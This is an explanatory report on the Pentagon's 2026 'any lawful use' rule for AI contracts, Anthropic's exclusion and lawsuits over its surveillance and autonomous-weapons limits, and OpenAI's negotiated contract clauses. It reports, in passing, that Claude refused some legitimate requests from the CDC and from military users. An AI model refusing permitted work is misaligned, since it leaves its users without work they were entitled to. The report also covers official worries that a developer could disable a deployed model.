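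CDAO had orders to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, and objectivity would become a primary criterion for choosing models. It also had to arrange with vendors to field their newest models within 30 days of public release, which would be another primary criterion. Security approval alone had been taking far longer than 30 days, as OpenAI had complained to the White House in 2025. To meet the new deadline, officials would have to reuse earlier approvals or do much of the testing before a model came out.

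Hegseth said the department had to eliminate "blockers" in areas including security approvals, testing and contracting. He created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board comes under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who promised to "match the velocity of America's AI industry", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

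### What became of the older requirements

The passage on usage policies appears under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" on responsible AI with "hard-nosed realism". In a speech three days later, Hegseth defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely" and within the laws that govern the department, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

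The 2020 principles set standards beyond legality. Hegseth's definition keeps security, which was part of the "reliable" principle, and adds objectivity, but it leaves out human judgment, traceability and the ability to shut a system off.

Hegseth did not repeal any of the older requirements by name. The memo's public text mentions neither the 2020 principles nor Directive 3000.09, although the memo also has a classified annex.

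| Older requirement | What the memo contains on the subject | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible: personnel use judgment and care | Nothing | Left standing |
| Equitable: minimize unintended bias | A ban on "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers | Left standing, with a different emphasis |
| Traceable: staff understand the system and can audit its data | Nothing | Left standing |
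| Reliable: testing across the life cycle | Testing is among the areas to clear of "blockers" | Left standing, but the board can waive tests that no statute requires |
| Governable: the department can shut the system off | Nothing | Left standing |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Nothing | Left standing; the president ordered an update in June 2026 |
| CDAO's generative AI guidance of 2024 | CDAO must align all existing AI policy guidance with the memo | Uncertain |

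The last row matters most for generative AI. Hegseth did not specify which parts of the guidance conflicted with his orders. A rule requiring staff to check a chatbot's answers probably does not conflict with them, but a rule requiring a team to finish a long series of tests before fielding a new model might.

It is also unclear whether the board can waive the weapon reviews required by Directive 3000.09. The board can waive "non-statutory requirements," and the directive is not a statute. But the directive leaves such waivers to the Deputy Secretary, who outranks Michael.

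The "equitable" principle and the ban on ideological tuning conflict less than they appear to. Suppose a medical chatbot underestimates the risk of a disease in women because most of its sources describe men. The memo would permit retraining it to correct the error, because its answers would become more truthful. A cautious official might still avoid the retraining for fear that someone would call it ideological.

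*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the strategy, argues that the memo turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception. The argument is persuasive on testing, though the old rules still apply until the board waives them. The commentary also objects that contracting officers received no method for evaluating objectivity. Without one, they have a lot of discretion over which models to reject.

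### Where the rule came from

Hegseth credited no company with any part of the strategy, and no advice from developers under the July 2025 agreements is public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not ask for an "any lawful use" rule in their 2025 submissions to the White House. There is no public evidence that any developer proposed the rule, though one with few limits of its own could have gained from a rule that hurt stricter rivals. The grade for the claim that developers requested the rule is "none found".

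The evidence that the rule was a response to developers' limits is much better. It comes mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the department. The court treated the following account as undisputed.

In the fall of 2025, the department and Anthropic began discussing whether to offer the company's Claude model on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, began exchanging emails and draft contract language with Michael on December 4. Hegseth signed the memo five weeks after that exchange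 began.

The memo's tracking numbers end in "25", so officials probably began processing it before the new year, during the email exchange. In his January speech, Hegseth said the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars". According to the court, news coverage linked this remark to the talks with Anthropic.

*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) traced the conflict with Anthropic to the January memo. But the court's account, published five months after the article, shows that the department had made the same demand of Anthropic months before Hegseth signed the memo. The memo extended that demand to every supplier.

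Anthropic's refusal can't have caused the original demand, because the demand came first. But Anthropic and OpenAI already had usage policies that limited military work when the talks began. The memo targets "usage policy constraints", the developers' own term, and the department knew about these policies from its contracts. The claim that developers' usage policies prompted the rule is therefore graded "probable". The claim that Anthropic's refusal led Hegseth to make the rule department-wide is graded only "possible", since he may have wanted the same terms for everyone anyway.

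If the "probable" grade is right, developers' attempts to limit what the military did with their models led the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide policy against buying models with such limits, the opposite of what the developers wanted.

The memo's ban on ideological tuning has a different origin. Its language is similar to that of President Trump's July 2025 executive order against "woke AI". Supplier influence on the ban is graded "none found".

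### What suppliers gained

The 30-day target favors companies that release new models often, as frontier developers do. It resembles OpenAI's 2025 request for faster security approvals. However, Task Force Lima had already recommended approvals that several offices could share, and Hegseth had his own reasons for wanting speed. The grade for developers' influence on the target is "possible".

Hegseth also told CDAO to measure staff use of each AI system and to base future funding mainly on usage and effects on the mission. This helps companies whose products are already popular, but may do less for a specialized tool that a few hundred analysts badly need.

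Another order requires program managers to buy AI systems with open interfaces, so that a different company can replace a component without the original contractor's help. Defense One (2026) described this as generally favorable to startups. A frontier developer can more easily add its model to a system that a traditional contractor built, but the department can also more easily replace that model if the developer objects to how the military uses it. The order therefore strengthens the department's position when it insists on "any lawful use".

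### How the rule works in a contract

The department normally buys commercial software under the license the seller offers to the public, unless the terms conflict with federal law or don't meet the department's needs. That license can include a usage policy. If a military office uses the model for something the policy prohibits, it breaches the agreement even if the use is legal. The developer can object, and may be able to suspend the service or end the contract.

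Under an "any lawful use" term, the developer has no contractual right to object to the department's use unless that use is illegal. The term does not change what is legal, and the Constitution, surveillance statutes and the law of war still apply.

The department's lawyers and the officials who want to use the model are the first to decide what is lawful. Tillipman calls the government "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". A court might disagree later, but only if someone learns about the use and has the right to sue.

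A developer has weak remedies even when it has a good argument. Under an ordinary defense contract, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money afterward. Prototype agreements are outside the statute that governs those disputes, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. If another contractor has built the model into its own system, the developer may have no direct agreement with the department about that use. The developer could withdraw its model, but the use it objected to would already have happened.

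The rule may also apply to refusals and filters, which can block a request even when the contract permits it. Tillipman argues that the memo's phrase about models "free from usage policy constraints" could cover both. That reading is reasonable, but the order to the acquisition office concerns only contract language. A contract that permits any lawful use and also lets the developer run a filter needs to specify which term prevails when the filter blocks a lawful request.

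For Claude, the contract was the more important limit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the department's systems and could not directly see how the department used the model. The policy therefore depended on officials complying with it.

There is a good argument for the rule. Officials answer to elected leaders, Congress and the courts, whereas a developer answers mainly to its owners. Without the rule, a military that uses models from several companies would also have to track several lists of prohibited uses, which the companies could change. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of All Lawful Use* grants that the standard seems rational at first, because governments have legal duties to protect their citizens' rights. The main question is whether the law is adequate for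 what the models can do.

### A legal search that a usage policy would bar

Suppose a defense office buys a year of phone location records for one million adults in an American region from a data broker. The office wants a language model to summarize each person's routine and flag anyone whose movements resemble those of known foreign agents.

Under *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision, the government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over long-term location records. But the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the decision required a warrant for records it could buy. In this example, the department's lawyers agree, and the office follows all the other rules on handling Americans' data.

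If an analyst spent 10 minutes on each of a million people, the search would take about 167,000 hours, or 83 years of full-time work. A model that took three seconds per person, with 1,000 copies running at once, would finish in 50 minutes. Both searches are legal under the lawyers' reading, but until recently the time analysts needed protected most people from being searched this way.

A policy that prohibits mass surveillance of Americans would bar the model's search, but under an "any lawful use" term the office could go ahead. The developer could still refuse to sell its next model, or train that model to decline such requests, but it could not claim a breach of contract.

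Amodei made this argument in his emails to Michael, writing that AI enables surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) similarly warns that AI could link datasets and infer people's networks or intentions, even if the government obtained every dataset legally. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT (2026), told a federal appeals court that existing law does not adequately protect people from this kind of surveillance.

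Congress could require a warrant for purchased location records. Searching them without one would then be unlawful, so an "any lawful use" term would not cover it, whichever company supplied the model. Until Congress acts, a developer's policy may be the only limit on such searches.

### Implementation up to December 2026

As of February 2026, the department had not published its "any lawful use" language, according to Inside Government Contracts. No standard clause appears to have become public since, so it is unclear whether the acquisition office met its July deadline. If the department adopts one, it could spread quickly across contracts. A contracting policy official told Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) that contracting officers use a "clause logic service", software that helps them select clauses for each contract.

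The department has applied the idea in individual agreements. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational purposes", as GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reported. Anthropic was not among them because the department had excluded it after the company refused to give up its last two limits. Litigation over the exclusion has not overturned the rule. Even the district court that ruled mostly for Anthropic in August wrote that the department was free to choose its AI vendor.

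President Trump went further in a national security memorandum of June 5, 2026. It bars companies from disabling models that the military has deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). Companies also need prior approval to alter models in military use, according to *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'* (Chen, 2026). Hegseth's rule covered what the department may do with a model, while these provisions restrict what the supplier may do after delivery. They matter most for models that a developer runs on its own cloud. The ban would have made little practical difference for the copies of Claude on the department's systems, because Anthropic had no way to change them or shut them down.

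The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, drafted a similar clause. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a license to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose", as quoted by Tech Policy Press. According to Tillipman, it would also have barred AI systems from refusing to produce outputs because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

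Unlike Hegseth, GSA asked for public comments on its AI contract clause. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to a revised version, partly because it might exclude open-source AI. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final text incorporated some of the comments. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists new definitions for open models, a subject the companies had raised. This is better evidence of suppliers changing a rule in their favor than anything known about the Pentagon's memo, although it concerns civilian purchasing. The final clause took effect on October 19 and still overrides any conflicting terms of service.

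The next day, the Pentagon published contract language for a different part of Hegseth's "responsible AI" passage. John Tenaglia, who heads its contracting policy, issued templates for buying language models that meet the White House's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a form for choosing what vendors must disclose and template wording for solicitations and contracts. The White House standards are mandatory, but each office can adapt the templates to the risks of its purchase.

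Hegseth had asked CDAO for benchmarks, but the templates rely on information from vendors. Tenaglia's office acknowledged that a buyer will usually learn more from companies closer to the model's original developer. An office that buys a chatbot from a reseller may therefore learn little about how the developer trained the underlying model.

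## Anthropic's two limits and its exclusion

Anthropic's limits already applied on military systems when Hegseth told the Defense Department to stop accepting such terms. US defense and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and in March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. It got Claude Gov through the platforms of other companies, which had agreed to follow Anthropic's usage policy.

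### A looser policy with two bans left in it

Anthropic's policy for military work had fewer restrictions than its policy for commercial customers. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

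Anthropic defended its ban on autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. A better model could in principle remove that objection. Its ban on domestic surveillance was also partly technical, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But Anthropic also opposes such surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported, and improving the model would not change that.

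Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare was stricter than the department's rules. Directive 3000.09 allows an autonomous weapon that has passed realistic tests and, in most cases, a senior review. The ban would have kept Claude out of even those weapons.

Neither side disputes that these limits were in the terms for military work or that they came from Anthropic. They are graded "documented" as limits on the use of one company's product. In the cases so far, they are the first use limits from a frontier developer to receive that grade.

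### Did the bans change what the military did?

No public record shows that either limit stopped a military task. While the limits were in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and approved Claude for sensitive unclassified work. Anthropic said that, outside the negotiations over the limits, its government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

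In court, the government relied on two incidents. In one, in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem. The CDC is a civilian agency, and the court's account does not connect the refusals to weapons or surveillance.

The other incident involved US forces' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. News articles that Anthropic submitted as evidence reported that the company had expressed concern to Palantir about Claude's use in the operation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Under Secretary Michael wrote that an executive's questions about a sensitive operation abroad had "raised material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working.

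Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the use. Michael himself wrote that the contract clearly permitted it. In this case, the department's best example, Anthropic asked a question, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop the use.

The appeals court that later ruled for the department noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). These refusals by the model are separate from the bans in the contract.

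The grade for the two bans' effect on military conduct is "none found". This is weak evidence that they had no effect, because an officer who knows the terms may never propose a prohibited use, and Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude. Still, both sides seem to have been arguing mainly about future uses.

### From the ultimatum to the removal order

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to Anthropic, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

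He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply what national defense requires, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the case in San Francisco, pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the designation treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and use of the Act treated it as essential.

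Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

More than an hour before the deadline on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defense. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks.

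The formal steps came after the announcement. Michael finished a four-page memo on the risks on March 2, Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That same morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon announced the designation on March 5. Its chief information officer then ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. (The courts' accounts date this order March 5 and March 6.)

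Lockheed Martin quickly said it would look to other language model providers, while Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on non-defense projects. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with questions. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

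### Vendors and the chain of command

The Pentagon would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use of a critical capability, according to a statement quoted in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026).

Michael was referring to a conversation on December 4, 2025, in which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told officials that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Officers would understandably object to that. For example, a ship's crew facing a swarm of armed drones might want software to choose which to shoot down, because people are too slow. If the crew had to phone a company first, the drones might arrive before anyone answered.

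Amodei replied that the two exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". He accepted that the department makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

Anthropic is right that a general ban differs from a veto over individual missions. The department knows about the ban in advance and can plan to use another model. But someone still has to interpret the ban. Anthropic might well have said that it did not cover shooting down unmanned drones, and reasonable people could disagree about whether searching 50,000 Americans' records counts as mass surveillance. Such questions can come up in the middle of an operation. If Michael's account is accurate, the offer of exceptions made this problem worse. Anthropic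 presumably meant the offer as flexibility, but it would have replaced a fixed rule with case-by-case decisions by the company.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues in a statement published by the institute that it may not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a good argument for choosing another supplier but a weaker one for calling Anthropic a security risk, particularly when Anthropic had offered to help with the switch.

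Many critics of the designation made a similar distinction. A group of former officials and policy experts, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, wrote to lawmakers that Congress had intended the power for companies influenced by foreign adversaries. They said using it against an American firm that would not remove safeguards was a "category error".

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue twice. One law, section 3252 of the military procurement code, dates from the defense authorization act for 2011 and concerns the department's national security systems. Anthropic challenged that designation before Lin in San Francisco. The other was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which requires challenges to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

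Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtained AI during the U.S. war with Iran, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

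The final rulings differed on almost every point.

| Question | San Francisco, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who won? | Anthropic, on nearly all claims | The department, 2 to 1 |
| Whose conduct does the law cover? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No, because the law is about covert sabotage | Yes, and its motives are irrelevant |
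| Why did the department exclude it? | Mainly its public criticism | Its refusal of an essential contract term |
| Did it need a hearing beforehand? | Yes, because nothing was urgent | No, a chance to respond afterward was enough |
| Were milder measures considered? | The record contains no such discussion | A "clean break" was a reasonable choice |

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. Besides ruling on the designation, Lin had also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against commercial dealings, which the government conceded had no legal basis.

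### What makes Claude a risk?

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. In San Francisco the government stopped defending that claim, because Anthropic had shown that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin concluded that the government's only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was distrust, based largely on the company's statements to the press.

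The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, focused on future versions of Anthropic's models. They reasoned that the military will want newer models, since it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic decides how each new version behaves. Under the 2018 law, a supply chain risk exists if someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

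Testing a new version before installation reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the version refuses one in every 1,000 requests of a certain kind. Testers who try 500 such requests have about a 61% chance of seeing no refusals, so an officer might be the first to discover the problem. Models from OpenAI and Google carry the same risk, so the majority's reasoning must depend on some difference between Anthropic and those companies. The obvious candidate is Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term.

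This is the weakest part of the majority's reasoning. A contract term does not control how a model behaves, so Anthropic could have accepted "all lawful uses" and still trained Claude to refuse some of them. The government made a similar point in San Francisco when it argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have prevented the company's exclusion. Anthropic's refusal to accept the term matters only as a sign of what it might do later. It is some evidence, because a company that insists on a limit in writing may also want to build it into the model. But Anthropic had already supplied Claude Gov with a monitor that could not intervene in the model's answers and whose results the company could not see.

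Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of "manipulate". The word appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she argued that it must also refer to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

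If Henderson is right about the consequences, the ruling affects the influence of every developer that sells to the military. Normally, a supplier that holds out for a limit risks only the contract. Under the majority's reading, it may also lose its business with other defense contractors, at least for their military work. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the decision leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts as a risk.

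### Rehearing and the move to other models

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small sample, but the split among the panel's judges also makes a rehearing more plausible. Neither side had announced a settlement.

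In the meantime the department has replaced Claude almost completely. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Work on Maven, Palantir's system for military intelligence and operations, had moved months earlier. The department slightly missed its 180-day deadline, which fell at the beginning of September.

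It is hard to tell how the change affected performance. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either, but he was a party to the dispute and gave no measurements. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed the government's platform, which did not allow users to build AI agents or connect the model to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

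The government continued some work with Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work, and Amodei discussed it with White House officials. News reports that month indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Officials may also have thought Mythos was too useful to give up, whatever they thought of Anthropic.

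Michael said that depending on one model was one of the department's mistakes, regardless of any dispute with Anthropic. CDAO had signed agreements with four developers in July 2025, so it was already considering other suppliers. Anthropic's influence on the move to several models is graded "possible". The move weakens the bargaining position of the next developer that asks for a limit, because the department can replace any one model more easily than it could replace Claude.

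### What the refusal produced

Anthropic's refusal did not lead the Pentagon to adopt either limit as a rule. The department demanded access for every lawful purpose both before and after the refusal. The grade for a new department-wide use limit is "none found".

The Pentagon gave at least one public assurance about the two uses Anthropic wanted to limit. On February 26, the day Amodei refused, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote on X that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic's influence on the statement is graded "probable" because Parnell was responding to the dispute and addressed exactly the two uses at issue, although nobody in the department credited Anthropic. The statement is not binding, and it leaves open what counts as mass surveillance and how much human involvement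 is enough.

The two sides may have come close to agreeing on a firmer assurance in private. They exchanged draft contract language for three months, and Michael's March 4 email suggests he thought they were near an agreement. But they never signed one, so whatever the department was prepared to promise Anthropic is not binding.

The clearest new rule to follow the dispute restricts suppliers. Michael warned in a March memo that Anthropic might disable its technology during a war, and in June the president barred companies from disabling models that the military has deployed. The White House did not name Anthropic as the reason, but the ban closely matches the warning and came only three months later. The claim that the dispute prompted the ban is graded "probable".

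## OpenAI's February 2026 agreement and its negotiated limits

Hours after Hegseth excluded Anthropic on February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon had accepted limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in a new agreement. The limits sounded much like Anthropic's, but OpenAI had reached them by loosening a stricter rule, and its contract worked differently from the one Anthropic had wanted.

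### The end of the "military and warfare" ban

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare." The company then rewrote the page without announcing the change. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others and still banned developing or using weapons, but dropped the reference to military work.

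OpenAI first said it wanted a clearer and more readable policy. Its spokesman, Niko Felix, later added that it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the update gave it "the ability to have these discussions". The second explanation is more convincing because the old ban was already clear.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, said the narrower wording could let OpenAI support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve developing weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought the new policy put more emphasis on obeying the law than on safety. Two years later, critics made the same complaint about OpenAI's contract.

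### Three days of talks

OpenAI began negotiating over classified networks on Wednesday, February 25, and signed that Friday, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), a newsletter post that draws partly on private sources. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later called the deal "definitely rushed". The company said it had wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and AI developers and had asked the department to offer every developer the same terms.

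On February 28, OpenAI published three "red lines" and an excerpt from the contract. The red lines ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions. The excerpt starts by allowing the department to use the models "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols".

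Anthropic had refused to accept "all lawful uses" without two exceptions that would apply even to uses the law permitted. Tillipman argues that OpenAI's contract instead defines its limits by referring to laws and policies that the government interprets. This difference would explain why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limits on the same day it punished Anthropic for insisting on similar ones.

### The autonomous weapons clause in full

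The department agreed not to use OpenAI's models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore forbids a use only if the model is directing the weapon independently and an existing rule requires human control in that situation.

A former CIA lawyer writes in *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* (In Re Arkansas) that only a handful of statutes restrict the military's choice of weapons, such as the ban on chemical and biological arms, and that none of them is relevant to AI. No case law addresses whether the Constitution requires a person to direct a weapon. The remaining limits are in the Pentagon's own policy, chiefly Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve each shot.

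The table shows how the clause would probably apply to four ways the Navy could use an OpenAI model connected to a group of armed drone boats guarding a strait.

| Use of the model | Does a rule require human control? | Does the clause forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator selects each target and the model steers the boats | Yes, if the boats are approved only for this use | No, because the model is not acting independently |
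| The model selects targets within an area and time limit that a commander set, and senior officials have approved the weapon | Only "appropriate" judgment, which the commander's decisions may satisfy | Probably not |
| The same, but the Navy skipped a mandatory senior review | Same as above, because a review is not human control | Probably not, although the Navy has broken the directive |
| Department policy requires an operator to select every target, and a crew lets the model do it | Yes | Yes |

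In the third case, OpenAI might argue that the Navy had ignored "well-established safety and oversight protocols". In the fourth, the crew has already violated department policy, so the clause adds no new prohibition, but it gives OpenAI its own grounds for complaint. Anthropic's ban would have covered the last three cases.

The word "independently" narrows the clause further. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) warns about systems in which a person technically approves each decision without really reviewing it. He cites Israel's Lavender targeting system, whose users spent less than a minute on each target. If a sailor approves the model's targets that quickly, the department could still say the model is not directing the weapon independently.

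The contract also requires rigorous testing in realistic conditions before the department deploys AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The directive already requires this for weapons. The contract refers to "systems" rather than "weapon systems", which could make its requirement broader, but it cites the directive as the source, so the scope is probably the same.

### If the policy changes

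OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the department must meet the current standards even if it later relaxes them. The published text only partly supports this claim. The sentence on testing cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated January 25, 2023, but the clause on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date.

Tillipman, in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), considers the date suggestive but not conclusive. The answer depends on whether the agreement's unpublished text incorporates the rules as they stood on a fixed date or includes the government's later amendments.

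The difference could matter soon because President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026. If the new version drops the requirement for human judgment and the clause follows current policy, the department will have weakened OpenAI's limit without asking the company. If the clause is instead tied to the 2023 version, the old standard will still apply to OpenAI's models, though that standard already permits the second case in the table.

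If the department changed its directive to require a person to approve every strike, a clause that follows current policy would become stricter too, but a clause tied to the 2023 version would not.

OpenAI also agreed to supply its models only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as the computer inside a drone, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on such a device. That is reasonable for a weapon that has to keep working when an enemy jams its communications, but a drone boat with a working satellite link could take instructions from a model in a distant data center. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the restriction made no difference because models used with weapons would run in the cloud anyway.

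### High-stakes decisions

OpenAI's third red line, which Anthropic did not have, covers automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract's version is again narrower and prohibits using the models to take over high-stakes decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under existing law, regulation or policy.

For example, if a regulation requires an official to approve the removal of someone's security clearance, the clause prevents the department from letting the model decide. But the clause allows the model alone to set the order in which investigators review people's clearances if no rule requires an official to approve it, even though being near the top could damage someone's career. The red line might cover both decisions.

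### Surveillance before and after March 2

The original surveillance clause mainly lists existing law. The department must handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), Executive Order 12333 on intelligence activities, and other rules. It may not use the models for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". It also may not use them for domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts police work by the military, and other laws allow it.

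This did not address the purchase of Americans' data from brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune that such purchases were lawful (*OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, 2026). Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, wrote on X that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to acquire or analyze commercial data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) showed that the Pentagon, at least, disagreed, since defense agencies had done so for years. If OpenAI's negotiators shared Mulligan's belief, they may have thought a promise to obey the law was enough.

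After a public backlash, OpenAI and the department added two sentences to the agreement, which OpenAI published on March 2. The first prohibits the department, consistent with applicable laws, from "intentionally" using the models for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The second records the department's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the purchase or use of commercial personal data.

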